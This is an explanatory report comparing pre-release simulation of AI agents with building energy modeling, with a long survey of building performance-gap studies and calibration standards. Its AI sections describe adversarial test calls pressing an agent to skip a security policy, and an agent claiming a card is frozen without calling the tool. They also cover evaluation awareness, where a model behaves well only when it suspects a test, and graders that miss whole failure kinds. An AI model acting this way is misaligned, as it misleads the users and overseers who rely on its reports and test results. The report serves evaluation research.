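# How far simulation before release can predict the behavior of deployed AI agents

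## What simulation before release predicts, and why buildings offer a comparison

Pre-deployment simulation means testing an AI system before release in an imitation of its intended setting. The system might answer an invented customer, edit a copy of a code repository or query a made-up database. Its developer then treats its behavior there as evidence of how it will behave with real customers, code and data. Testing it on live accounts instead would risk the harm that the developer wants to predict. Building engineers similarly have to predict how much energy a building will use before it is built, and they have used computer models to do so for decades. They also have decades of meter readings to check their predictions against, while AI developers mostly lack comparable records.

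This report covers AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools, changing files or operating devices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of agents already in use, uses a similar definition. It includes only systems that have write access to a computer, choose their own tools and do most of a task independently while relying on a person for critical decisions. Write access is a major reason agents are hard to test. Each step can change the state from which the next step starts, so mistakes can spread and compound, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes.

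### One simulated test, from task to verdict

In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 test calls for "Riley", a telephone agent that handles card services for a fictional bank. Their employer, Veris AI, runs the platform that hosts the tests. In one call, a customer has lost an active card and wants a replacement. Bank policy requires Riley to freeze a card before ordering a new one, but the caller has private instructions to press Riley to skip the freeze.

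Before the call, the platform starts a fresh copy of the bank's card service and fills its database with records that fit the caller's story. A simulated user, a language model playing the customer, then speaks to Riley over an audio line. Riley has to ask for the last four digits of the card, then for a name and either an address or a phone number, and can't disclose anything until the answers match the record. Riley has five tools for tasks such as finding a card, changing its status and requesting a replacement, and each runs a real database query. If Riley wrongly refuses, the caller can insist or demand a supervisor. The caller also decides when to hang up, so Riley cannot pass by stalling.

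A language model grades each call. It reads the transcript, every tool call and every row that the database returned, and checks them against conditions that the researchers fixed beforehand. In the lost-card call, Riley passes only if it followed the policy's steps in order. The grader needs the tool calls as well as the transcript because an agent can say that a card is frozen without having called the tool to freeze it. Checking only the final database would wrongly pass an agent that ordered the replacement before freezing the card. Across eleven voice agents and 3,300 calls, Meyer and colleagues counted 63.1 percent of calls as successes.

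The inputs, the tools, the user and the grader in this test all stand in for real ones. A program generated the 100 scenarios from Riley's policy, and the researchers reviewed them. Adversarial pressure was deliberately added to 32 of them, so the 63.1 percent figure applies only to this set of calls and not to any actual bank's. OpenAI instead takes its inputs from real use. Its method, which it calls deployment simulation, keeps the opening part of a past conversation (the prefix) and has an unreleased model write the next reply.

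Tools vary even more from test to test. Riley's database is working software with invented contents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) represents a customer's phone as a database entry in which airplane mode is one of the settings. The simulated user can switch it off when the agent asks, and the result depends on whether the entry shows a working connection at the end. Some tests have no working software behind the tools. In Petri, an open-source program for auditing models, one model plays the user and also makes up the tools' results (Meridian Labs, *Petri Concepts*). A program that invents or reconstructs tool results is a tool simulator, and its mistakes can count against the agent. In *OccuBench* (2026), agents with correct strategies failed because simulators invented rooms, left a specialist off a duty roster or enforced rules that the task did not contain.

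Simulated users and graders also make errors. Barres and colleagues reported an error rate of 16 percent for their simulated phone customer, whose behavior they had limited to a fixed set of phone functions, and 40 percent for the simulated shopper in an earlier retail test. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on one benchmark. A researcher then found several faults, including that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness (the software that passes a model's tool calls along and returns the results), the model scored 95 percent.

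### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

A simulated test may support the claim that an agent can fail in a certain way, or that version B fails more often than version A. It may also support a claim about the rate of failure after release, for example that Riley will skip the freeze in one out of a thousand calls from real customers.

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on which of these predictions its user wants to make. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended application, within the range of conditions it is meant to cover. Developers must validate the model separately for each question it has to answer, and it may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. They should also set the acceptable error before building the model, or very early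 on. Too large an error under any one set of conditions is enough to make the model invalid, so success under many sets does not guarantee validity everywhere. On this account, no one can judge whether a simulation is realistic without knowing what it is for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies similar distinctions to AI tests, examining whether each test measures the property it names, whether it covers that property fully, and whether its findings carry over to other settings.

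A claim that a failure is possible needs the least evidence, because one reproduced failure is enough. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that reproducing a failure settles whether the model is capable of it, which no number of clean runs can do. The scenario need not be typical, but it must be one that could arise in use, and somebody has to check that the agent, not the tool simulator, caused the failure.

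Comparing two versions requires the same tasks, tools and grader for both, and many trials. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails in 1 percent of trials has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Detecting that a new version has halved that rate, with an 80 percent chance of success, takes about 3,679 trials for each version. A comparison can still be useful when the simulation is somewhat unrealistic, because an error that shifts both results equally cancels out. Similarly, in a robotics case from *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a learned video model underestimated how often a robot controller succeeded but tracked how the controller's performance varied across unfamiliar conditions, with a correlation of 0.86. But the errors may not be equal, and if version B happens to do better than version A with simulated customers in particular, that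 difference will distort the comparison.

A predicted failure rate is the hardest prediction to support, because the test inputs have to resemble real use. Suppose an agent fails only in certain situations. If those situations almost never occur in testing but almost always occur in real use, the agent could get a perfect test score and still fail almost constantly after release. Kaur concludes that a clean test result puts no upper limit on failures in deployment without an assumption about how the test inputs relate to real ones.

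Deployment simulation is an attempt to earn that assumption. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's procedure in five steps:

1. Draw prefixes at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Let the candidate model write the next reply to each.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
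4. Freeze a grader for each known kind and count how often it occurs.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic.

They then judge the forecast by whether it missed an important new kind of failure, whether it got the direction of change right, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones. Those standards correspond fairly well to possibility, comparison and rate. The typical rate forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, and a few were off by much more.

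### How a building energy model works

A building energy model is a program that calculates a building's energy use from a description of the building and how people use it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Building Energy Modeling* lists inputs that include the building's shape and materials, its lighting, heating and cooling equipment, and the controls for that equipment. The inputs also include local weather and schedules for when people are present, what they plug in and where they set the thermostat. The program works through a full year in steps of an hour or less.

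Heat escapes through a wall at a rate of *U* × *A* × Δ*T*, where *U* is how easily heat passes through the wall, *A* is the wall's area and Δ*T* is the temperature difference between inside and outside. A wall of 20 square meters with a *U* of 0.3 watts per square meter per degree loses 120 watts when the air outside is 20 degrees colder. For every hour, the program adds up such flows, accounts for heat from sunlight, people and machines, and calculates how much the heating or cooling system must supply. The parts affect one another. Efficient lamps, for instance, give off less heat, which lowers the need for cooling in summer and raises the need for heating in winter. ASHRAE's *Energy Estimating and Modeling Methods*, a chapter in the handbook of the main American engineering society for heating and cooling, says the main advantage of working forward from a physical description is that the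 building does not have to exist yet.

Once a building exists, its measured energy use often differs from the prediction. This difference is called the energy performance gap. *Ten questions regarding buildings, occupants and the energy performance gap* (Mahdavi and Berger, 2024) lists possible causes. Builders may depart from the design, and installed equipment may not run as specified. The weather may differ from the standard weather file, neighboring buildings may change the wind and shade, and occupants may come and go at different hours and open windows that were shut in the model. The software may be too crude, or its user may have entered the wrong numbers. The metering can also be incomplete or faulty.

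Some of these calculations, such as those for energy certificates, assume standard conditions and were never meant to forecast a building's actual energy use. Mahdavi and Berger compare the certificate to the fuel economy figure for a new car, which comes from a fixed test and does not predict how much fuel a particular driver will use. A mismatch between the certificate and the energy bill therefore does not mean that the calculation failed. A fixed benchmark for agents, such as Riley's 100 calls, is more like the certificate than a forecast.

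### Where the comparison holds

| | Building energy model | Test of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the prediction | Fabric, equipment and controls | AI model and its harness |
| People | Occupancy and thermostat schedules | Simulated users, or prefixes from past users |
| Surroundings | Weather file, neighboring buildings | Databases, websites and other tools |
| Check afterwards | Energy meter | Production monitoring |
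| Typical change to predict | Retrofit | New model version |

Retrofitting a building is the closest match to releasing a new model version. An engineer who plans to replace a building's windows can calibrate an energy simulation by adjusting its inputs until its output matches past bills, then swap the windows in the simulation to estimate the saving. Deployment simulation also holds past use fixed and swaps one component, the AI model. Both assume that people will behave as before, but residents may keep their living rooms warmer once heating costs less, and users may bring harder tasks to a more capable model.

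The comparison between meters and production monitoring is looser. A meter counts kilowatt-hours directly, but a person or an automated grader has to judge whether an agent's reply was a failure. Anthropic lists the lack of a reference answer to grade against as one drawback of monitoring live systems. OpenAI runs the same graders before and after release, which makes the forecast and the measurement comparable. But if the graders overlook a kind of failure, it will be absent from both figures, which would then agree while both being too low.

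### Where it breaks

A building model simulates everything, including the building, while most agent tests run the actual AI model that users will get and simulate only its surroundings. The advantage is that testers can observe the agent without a theory of how it works. Predicting what it will do in situations outside the test is harder. An engineer can calculate heat loss on a colder night than any on record because the equation still applies, but no comparable equation exists for a trained model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe tendencies that emerge without anyone teaching them and tend to appear unpredictably as models grow.

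Unlike a building, an AI model may also notice that it is being tested. According to Meridian Labs, the model under audit in Petri gets no signal that the conversation is a test. Anthropic, which created Petri before handing it over to Meridian Labs, is more cautious. It says a model can often work out from artificial details that it is in a test, and researchers then can no longer see how it behaves in general. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, worries testers more than an ordinary input error would, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test biases the result towards a pass.

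The last difference is that energy use is a running total, so an overestimate in March can offset an underestimate in July, whereas an agent's failure is a single event that either happens or doesn't. The worst kinds of failure may also be very rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit, in its experiments, at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10 percent chance of appearing at all in a simulation of one million. For failures that rare, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and red-teaming, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in use.

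## Surveys comparing predicted with measured energy use

*A Review of the Energy Performance Gap and Its Underlying Causes* (van Dronkelaar, Dowson and colleagues, 2016) compares the energy use predicted for 62 non-domestic buildings with the use measured after people moved in. Measured use exceeded predicted use by 34 percent on average, but the gap varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 percent. If the gaps followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the buildings would have used less energy than predicted, and about one in nine would have used more than twice the predicted amount.

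Some of the 34 percent may not be forecasting error, because some of the predictions behind such figures were not forecasts.

### Compliance calculations and forecasts

Researchers distinguish three kinds of gap between predicted and measured energy use. For the regulatory gap, the prediction comes from a compliance calculation, which assumes standard conditions to check a design against the rules. For the static gap, it comes from a performance model, which uses the working hours, equipment and temperatures expected in that building. For the dynamic gap, it comes from a model that engineers have already calibrated to the building, and they compare it with measured use over a longer period to look for faults. Van Dronkelaar and colleagues, in a *Corrigendum* (2016), credit this classification to their co-author Burman. They also removed the word "regulatory" from the title of their review,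 which discusses both compliance and performance models.

Suppose a compliance calculation gives an office 100 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, assuming a standard working day. A performance model that includes the tenant's late shift and server room gives 140, and the meter reads 150. The regulatory gap is 50 percent and the static gap is about 7 percent. Most of the regulatory gap comes from uses that the compliance rules leave out, so it would be wrong to quote the 50 percent as modeling error. The engineer then calibrates the performance model to the first year's reading. If the meter reads 170 in the second year, with the same weather and use, the difference of 20 suggests that something in the building has gone wrong.

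The largest of these surveys, *GAPxPLORE* (Cozza, Chambers and colleagues, 2019), measured the regulatory gap by comparing calculated with actual energy use for heating and hot water in homes. It used the database behind Switzerland's building energy certificates, which held about 50,000 buildings before the researchers removed implausible records. The median building used 11 percent less energy than calculated, and the housing stock as a whole used 6 percent less. Buildings with the worst label, G, used 40 percent less than calculated, while those with the second-best, B, used 12 percent more, so real buildings differ from one another less than their certificates suggest.

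A building's energy certificate can change while the building stays the same. In England and Wales, a non-domestic building's certificate gives it a band from A to G, based on how its modeled carbon emissions compare with those of a standard reference building. The calculation uses official figures for the emissions from each fuel, which the government revises. As *EPC Mirage* (2026) points out, a building may therefore move up a band because of a retrofit, a lower official emissions figure for electricity, or both.

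An agent's score on a standard benchmark resembles a compliance calculation because both assume standard conditions. A voice agent could pass 60 percent of the test calls written for Riley and 90 percent of the calls at a real bank without the benchmark being wrong, because nobody chose the test calls to represent that bank's customers. The score can also change while the model stays the same, as Claude Opus 4.5's did after repairs to the grader and harness. To turn the score into a forecast, a developer would have to replace the standard conditions with the expected ones, as performance modelers do. For Riley, these would include the share of real callers who will press it to skip the freeze.

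Some building programs, such as Australia's NABERS rating system, have started to rate measured performance instead of predictions. *Mitigating the Building Energy Performance Gap* (Odeh, 2025) examines the introduction of NABERS in the UK and concludes that explicit targets and checks after occupancy can reduce the gap, as long as the checks continue. *Closing the performance gap in Australia's commercial office sector* (Bell and Chapa, 2026) reports that the Green Building Council of Australia now uses NABERS data to check the predictions behind its Green Star certificates.

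### Accurate averages and inaccurate predictions

Design teams applying for certification from LEED, the leading American rating system for green buildings, submit an energy model of their project. *How Accurate is Energy Modeling in the Market?* (Frankel and Turner, 2008) compares these models with at least a year of energy bills for 91 buildings. It analyzes 20 of the buildings separately, including laboratories and data centers, because they use so much energy. The models fall between compliance calculations and forecasts, because they describe the actual design but LEED required every team to assume that plugged-in equipment accounts for a quarter of total energy use.

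For the remaining 71 buildings, measured use was 92 percent of predicted use. The models predicted average savings of 25 percent compared with a building that just meets the energy code, and measured savings averaged 28 percent. These predictions would have been accurate enough for a utility planning for the whole group.

The predictions were often far off for individual buildings. In more than half of them, measured energy use differed from the prediction by over 25 percent. Some used less than half the predicted energy, and at least one used more than 2.75 times the predicted amount. Differences in predicted use accounted for only a third of the variation in measured use (an *r*² of 0.33). Twenty-one percent of the buildings used more energy than the models had calculated for a version built only to code, so they saved no energy by that measure.

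These findings are compatible because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. For example, if four buildings are each predicted to use 100 units of energy and actually use 50, 80, 120 and 150, their total use matches the predicted 400, but the individual predictions are off by an average of 35 percent.

| Survey | Buildings | Prediction | Overall gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Dronkelaar and colleagues | 62 non-domestic | Compliance and performance models | +34% (mean) | Standard deviation of 55% |
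| Cozza and colleagues | Swiss homes with certificates | Compliance calculation, heating and hot water only | −11% (median) | −40% for label G, +12% for label B |
| Frankel and Turner | 71 with LEED certificates | Design model with a fixed share for equipment | −8% | Under 0.5 to over 2.75 times the prediction |

*A plus sign means that the buildings used more energy than predicted.*

As in the Swiss data, LEED buildings with the lowest predictions tended to use more energy than predicted, and those with the highest predictions tended to use less. Frankel and Turner suspect that the modelers knew too little about how buildings typically operate. But some of this pattern would appear even if the models had no overall bias, because random errors make the lowest predictions more likely to be too low. Anyone who chooses the design with the lowest predicted energy use should therefore expect it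 to use somewhat more than predicted.

### Predicted savings

Many engineers accept that their models predict total energy use poorly but trust them to compare options, because they expect errors common to both predictions to cancel. Shared errors can also cancel when a simulation is used to compare two versions of an agent. Retrofits show whether the errors in energy models cancel in practice.

Cozza and colleagues found 1,172 Swiss residential buildings with energy certificates from before and after a renovation. The median renovation achieved 62.7 percent of the calculated saving, a shortfall of 37.3 percent. When the researchers instead predicted the saving by subtracting the calculated use after the work from the building's actual use before it, the median renovation achieved 96.4 percent of the prediction.

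For example, suppose a house has a calculated energy use of 200 before renovation and 100 after, but its metered use is 160 before and 100 after. The renovation saves 60, which is 60 percent of the calculated saving, even though the calculation for the renovated house was exactly right. The error was entirely in the estimate of use before renovation, which the owner could have checked against an old bill. Cozza and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to such overestimates rather than to the quality of the renovation work.

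A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, since a household's energy use might have changed even without the retrofit. To address this, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, ran a randomized trial of the Weatherization Assistance Program, which uses federal money to pay for insulation, new furnaces and similar work in low-income homes. They could not bar eligible households from a public program, so they randomized encouragement to apply. They assigned roughly a quarter of a sample of about 34,000 Michigan households to receive phone calls, home visits and help with the paperwork. Participation rose from less than 1 percent to about 6 percent.

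Because assignment was random, the two groups should have used the same amount of energy on average without the encouragement. As long as the encouragement changed energy use only by getting more homes weatherized, dividing the difference in average use by the difference in participation gives the effect on the additional homes weatherized. For example, if the encouraged group used 1 percent less energy and had 5 percentage points more weatherized homes, weatherization would have cut energy use in those additional homes by 20 percent. Fowlie and colleagues tested whether encouragement affected energy use in households that never got the work, and found no effect.

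They estimated that energy use fell by about 20 percent, or 17 million British thermal units per home per year. The program's engineering model had projected a saving of 56 million, so the homes achieved about 30 percent of the projected saving. The published paper puts projected savings at more than three times the actual savings, up from 2.5 times in the 2015 working paper. The work cost about twice as much as the energy it saved was worth, although the program pays only for measures that the model projects will recover their cost.

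That rule may itself make the projections too optimistic. If the model overestimates the savings from some measures and underestimates them from others, the overestimated measures are more likely to pass the test, so the program will install more of them.

Energy savings could also fall short of predictions because families turn up the heat after a retrofit. Surveyors measured indoor temperatures in 688 homes on cold days and found that weatherized homes were 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest increase.

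### Dividing the shortfall among its causes

Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, studied more than 9,800 homes in the same program in Illinois. They trained a machine-learning model on energy use before weatherization, including that of homes still waiting for it, and used the model to estimate what each home would have consumed without weatherization. The study was not randomized, but families could not easily time the work to coincide with a change in their own energy use, because waits ranged from under 20 days to over a year. The engineering model had projected savings of 29 percent, but the homes saved about 15 percent.

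The engineering model in Illinois used no energy bills. In homes with low consumption, it overestimated energy use by a factor of up to 5.5 before the retrofit and up to 4 afterward. Christensen and colleagues note that the projected savings could still have been right if the two overestimates had been equal in amount, but the amounts differed.

The researchers then estimated how much of the shortfall each of three causes could explain:

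- **Modeling and measurement: up to 41 percent.** Most of this came from wall insulation. Homes that received more than $300 worth had a shortfall 13 to 20 percentage points larger than comparable homes that received none. The model may have assumed too much of the insulation, or auditors may have recorded the walls wrongly before the work. For new furnaces, by contrast, it seems to have slightly underestimated the savings.
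- **Workmanship: up to 43 percent.** This is how much the shortfall would shrink if every crew performed as well as the best 5 percent. It is a measure of possible improvement, and many of the other crews may have done acceptable work.
- **Higher demand for heating and cooling after the retrofit: up to 6 percent.**

The three figures are upper limits and cannot be added up, because the causes may overlap. Poorly installed wall insulation, for instance, could count toward both the modeling and workmanship figures. The researchers checked this and found that the best and worst fifths of contractors differed by only 2.1 percent in their shortfall on wall insulation, while the average shortfall was about 30 percent. Better installers would therefore have recovered little of the missing savings from walls, but a better model might have kept the program from promising those savings.

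### Technical causes in larger buildings

Larger buildings have more equipment that can be set up wrongly. In case studies of buildings certified under Minergie, a Swiss efficiency standard, Cozza and colleagues found that electricity use ranged from 3 percent below the calculated figure to 132 percent above it. A main reason for the gap was that ventilation systems ran on the wrong schedules. Proper commissioning, in which engineers test and adjust a building's systems before handing it over, should catch this fault, but a model that assumes the intended schedule can't reveal it. Heating use ranged from 44 percent below the calculated figure to 93 percent above it, and the causes included water circulating at higher temperatures than the standard assumes and occupants leaving windows open.

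Modelers also have to fill in details that nobody has decided yet. Van Dronkelaar and colleagues estimate that uncertainty about such specifications affects energy use by 20 to 60 percent, poor operation by 15 to 80 percent and occupant behavior by 10 to 80 percent. These ranges overlap too much to show which cause matters most. The modeler's skill is another factor, and the University of Bath's *Tighter building controls and better education needed* presents it as a newly identified cause of the gap.

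The gap between predicted and measured energy use also depends on the simulation software. In a case study, Odeh simulated a building with several programs, and the size of the gap varied substantially even with identical inputs. So a survey that reports a gap of 20 percent might have reported a different one if the design teams had used another program.

### Missing buildings and untraceable causes

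The buildings in these surveys are not a random sample. In 2007 the organization behind LEED invited the owners of all 552 buildings certified under its main program for new construction to take part in a study. Only 121, or 22 percent, supplied usable energy data, according to Turner and Frankel's *Green Building Performance Evaluation* (2008). The most common obstacle was that the building had no meter of its own, often because it shared one with a campus. The participating buildings resembled other LEED buildings in size, type and climate, but that doesn't show whether owners whose buildings performed poorly were less willing to share their data. Turner and Frankel checked that the submitted figures were plausible but did not audit them. In Switzerland, owners who apply for a certificate may pay more attention to energy than other owners, which could make the national gap between predicted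 and measured use look smaller than it is.

The comparisons are also rough. Frankel and Turner did not adjust the LEED models for the weather in the year of the bills or for the buildings' actual operating hours. Some of the scatter must come from these mismatches, and correcting for them would probably reveal smaller errors in the models. But a client who relied on the original prediction still faced the full difference between that prediction and the bills.

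More surveys like these would not establish what causes the gap. A review titled *Building Energy Performance Gap* found 331 articles on the gap from 2012 to mid-2023, yet Odeh still describes its causes and size as inconsistently understood and reported. A leaky wall, a badly set timer or a tenant who works late can each raise a building's annual energy use above the prediction by the same amount. To tell these causes apart, investigators have to go into the building and examine its systems, as Britain's PROBE studies did.

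## What building standards require of a model

Surveys of the energy performance gap describe how far predictions miss across many buildings, but an engineer deciding whether to accept a particular model needs a limit on the acceptable error. American guidance sets one for existing buildings with meters. For buildings not yet built, British guidance recommends a range of forecasts with the assumptions written down. Some developers in Australia and Britain also sign a contract to reach a stated level of measured performance.

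### Two measures of fit

The American limits apply to two statistics. Let *M*ᵢ be the measured energy use in interval *i*, which may be a month or an hour, and let *S*ᵢ be the simulated use in the same interval. Let *n* be the number of intervals and *A* the average of the measured values. The normalized mean bias error is

NMBE = 100 × Σ(*S*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ) / Σ*M*ᵢ

and the coefficient of variation of the root mean square error is

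CV(RMSE) = 100 × √[Σ(*S*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ)² / *n*] / *A*

NMBE and CV(RMSE) are both percentages. NMBE compares the totals, so over-prediction in one month can cancel under-prediction in another. CV(RMSE) squares each error before adding it, so errors don't cancel and large ones count disproportionately.

| Month | Meter | Model 1 | Error | Model 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 140 | 146 | +6 | 100 | −40 |
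| February | 110 | 112 | +2 | 100 | −10 |
| March | 90 | 95 | +5 | 100 | +10 |
| April | 60 | 59 | −1 | 100 | +40 |
| Total | 400 | 412 | +12 | 400 | 0 |

*Invented readings, in megawatt-hours.*

Model 1 has an NMBE of 12/400, or 3 percent. Its squared errors add up to 66 and average 16.5, the square root of which is about 4.1. Measured use averages 100, so the CV(RMSE) is 4.1 percent.

Model 2 predicts the same use every month, whatever the season. Its total is correct, so its NMBE is zero, but its squared errors add up to 3,400 and its CV(RMSE) is 29 percent. The Federal Energy Management Program (2024), which advises US government agencies on energy contracts, requires both statistics because errors can cancel out in the NMBE.

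The length of the interval matters as much as the choice of statistic. Suppose a building uses 30 kilowatt-hours in each of twelve daytime hours and 10 in each of twelve nighttime hours, but the model swaps the two values. Every monthly total is correct, so the NMBE and CV(RMSE) are both zero on monthly data. On hourly data the NMBE is still zero, but the CV(RMSE) is 100 percent because every hour is off by 20 kilowatt-hours, which equals the average hourly use.

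### The limits and their editions

| Readings | Period covered | NMBE | CV(RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | One year | within ±5% | up to 15% |
| Hourly | Chosen by the user, often one month | within ±10% | up to 30% |

These limits come from ASHRAE's Guideline 14, and the Federal Energy Management Program has adopted them. The 5 percent monthly limit applies to the total for the year, so a single month can be off by more. Model 1 would pass both monthly tests. Model 2 would pass the first, but its error on the second would be almost twice the limit.

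The current edition of the guideline dates from 2023. In October 2025 ASHRAE (2025) approved an addendum that revises the title, purpose and scope but does not change the limits. Compliance is voluntary. The Federal Energy Management Program also lets the parties to a contract adjust the limits to suit their project, but tells them to specify their calibration requirements in the plan for measuring the savings.

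Older tables of calibration limits often list a third set, from the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP). It allows an NMBE of 20 percent on monthly data, and an NMBE of 5 percent and a CV(RMSE) of 20 percent on hourly data. A graduate student looking for such limits in recent editions told the protocol's publisher, EVO, that the search led back to the 2002 edition. EVO agreed and recommended using ASHRAE and the federal program instead. The protocol defines broad types of method, including calibrated simulation, and EVO now leaves the numerical limits to other organizations.

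The names of the statistics have also caused confusion. Ruiz and Bandera (2017), in *Validation of Calibrated Energy Models*, traced one case to an earlier edition of Guideline 14, which gives the correct formula for NMBE but from one table onward calls the same quantity MBE. MBE, the plain mean bias error, is an amount of energy, so a limit of 5 percent makes no sense for it. Model 1 has an MBE of 3 megawatt-hours a month, which matches its NMBE of 3 percent only because average use is 100 megawatt-hours a month. In a building ten times the size, the MBE would be 30 megawatt-hours a month and the NMBE still 3 percent.

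Ruiz and Bandera sorted the resulting mistakes in journal articles into seven types. The most common, giving a correct formula the wrong name, is harmless. In worse cases, researchers compared an unnormalized figure with the percentage limit, or reported a percentage without a formula, so readers cannot check it.

The 2024 federal guidelines, published after their article, still write MBE for NMBE. They also describe the calculation as measured use minus simulated use, but the equation below that description subtracts measured from simulated. Because the limits are symmetrical, the order doesn't affect whether a model passes, but confusing the two could lead a modeler to raise a prediction that is already too high. ASHRAE (2024) corrected a larger error in its new edition, which had set a separate limit on bias in regression models at 0.005 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

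### What the limits were made for

Guideline 14 explains how to calculate the savings from a retrofit using bills from before and after the work. No meter can show what the building would have used without the retrofit, so someone has to estimate it, and one way is to use a calibrated model. Contractors often guarantee a certain saving, so both sides have a reason to agree in advance on how accurate the model must be.

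Under the federal procedure, the modeler collects at least twelve months of bills and runs the model with the weather from the same days. The modeler then adjusts the inputs until the model meets the limits. To estimate what the old building would have used, the modeler runs the same model with the weather and operating conditions from the year after the retrofit. Subtracting that year's metered use from the estimate gives the saving.

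A model within the limits can still misjudge that saving badly. Suppose the model estimates that the old building would have used 1,000 megawatt-hours, and the meter in the retrofitted building reads 800. The saving appears to be 200. If the model runs 5 percent too high, which the monthly limit allows, the old building would have used about 952 and the true saving is about 152. The 5 percent error in total use overstates the saving, which is what the contract pays for, by almost a third.

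Neither statistic can be calculated for an unbuilt design, because there are no values of *M*ᵢ. The federal guidelines allow a modeler to calibrate a model of a new building once the building has bills. They calculate the saving against a hypothetical version built only to code, which never has bills, so they suggest comparing that version with similar buildings. An engineer therefore can't cite the 5 percent limit as the expected accuracy of a design forecast, and most of the design models in Frankel and Turner's survey were off by far more than that. Meeting the limits also doesn't prove that a model's inputs are right, since several wrong inputs can together produce the right total.

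### Forecasts from a design

The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), a British professional body, publishes a method called *TM54 Evaluating operational energy use at the design stage* (second edition, 2022). It covers all of a building's energy use, including the equipment that compliance calculations leave out.

Dowson (2022) summarizes what the 2022 edition of CIBSE TM54 added. Modelers choose a method suited to the project at the start, and should consider modeling the heating and cooling system in detail if it will account for more than about 25 to 30 percent of energy use. They test how much the forecast changes when an assumption changes. They then present an expected result alongside a low, a high and a worst case, and compare these with benchmarks. In a standard table, they record each assumption and how confident they are in it, so that a reader can later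 tell which assumptions were wrong.

Building regulations in England have given such forecasts a legal role. For buildings of more than 1,000 square meters, the information handed over at completion should include a forecast of actual energy use in kilowatt-hours a year, broken down by fuel. TM54 is one accepted way to produce it. Dowson warns that a performance gap "will always exist" and that the client should understand this. The forecast doesn't commit anyone to achieving the result, and someone still has to check it against meter readings after handover.

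### A commitment to a measured rating

NABERS, the Australian system that rates buildings on measured performance, gives offices up to six stars. On the scale it set in 1999, 2.5 stars represented an average building. Developers of new offices were then at a disadvantage because they had no rating to show prospective tenants. Since 2002 they have been able to sign a Commitment Agreement, which lets them advertise a target rating before the building has any energy bills. The British version is called Design for Performance. NABERS UK's *Guide to Design for Performance* (2020) describes it as a contract to reach at least four stars, which stays in force until the finished building has a rating.

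The process runs as follows:

1. The developer signs the agreement and names a target.
2. A modeler simulates the building as its occupants are likely to use it.
3. An independent reviewer examines the model and the design.
4. The developer receives a license to promote the target.
5. Once the building has been in use for a year, an assessor rates it from its meters.

In *Commitment Agreements*, Bannister (2016), a practicing reviewer whose firm sells such reviews, examined how this had worked in Australia. The modeler must run "off-axis" scenarios, which combine operating failures with wrong assumptions to see whether the building would still reach its target. The reviewer must come from outside the design team, and the reviewer's company may not carry out the final rating.

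The agreement also limits what the developer is responsible for. Most targets cover only the "base building", meaning the heating, cooling and ventilation that the landlord provides, the elevators and the shared areas, but not the tenants' own lights and computers. Studies by Bannister's firm found that replacing an average tenant with one using four times as much electricity typically changed the base building's rating by less than 0.3 stars. Building owners accepted the scheme partly because they could control most of what it measured.

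Independent review has influenced designs less than its place in the process suggests. Design teams are free to ignore the advice, and in the early years most did. Many teams commission the review when the design is over 90 percent complete, too late for most large changes. Modelers who belong to the design team tend to choose mild off-axis scenarios because they want to confirm the design rather than challenge it. According to Bannister, the reviews helped mainly by teaching the industry, as designers applied the advice to their next project.

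Bannister also found that the models often predict total energy use about right but are less reliable for individual systems. They tend to overestimate fan energy and underestimate pump energy. A developer whose contract specifies only the total can overlook both errors.

### Results in Australia and Britain

Bannister counted 147 agreements that developers had signed for base buildings. Official records listed 44 as having reached their target, after 4.2 years on average. Eight had failed, 36 were overdue for a rating, one had ended early, and the rest were still in progress. Bannister found that 13 of the buildings not listed as successes had since reached their targets, which brought the success rate to about 63 percent of the agreements no longer in progress.

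Later figures are higher. The Green Building Council of Australia's *Australia’s green buildings performing as promised* (2021) covers 176 offices that had both a design certificate and a NABERS rating. Among those with Commitment Agreements, 91 percent met or exceeded their target. This sample includes only rated buildings, whereas Bannister's count includes buildings overdue for a rating, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much the industry improved.

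The council reports that 88 percent of all 176 offices achieved their modeled rating or came within half a star, up from 69 percent in 2012. According to NABERS, 67 percent achieved the rating and 21 percent fell up to half a star short. Half a star is a generous margin. In Bannister's figures for all-electric offices in Sydney, a 2.5-star office uses 183 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year and a 5-star office uses 86, so half a star averages about 19, or 22 percent of a 5-star office's energy use. The same calculation for Melbourne gives 36 percent.

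A building can also meet its target when the model predicted its energy use poorly, because doing far better than the target still counts as a success. NABERS reports that 36 percent of buildings with agreements exceed their target within their first two ratings. Modelers often make cautious assumptions to avoid promising too much, and Bannister notes that practically any modern design can achieve 4.5 stars, which was a common target. The high success rates therefore show that developers usually deliver at least what they promised, but they are much weaker evidence that the models are accurate.

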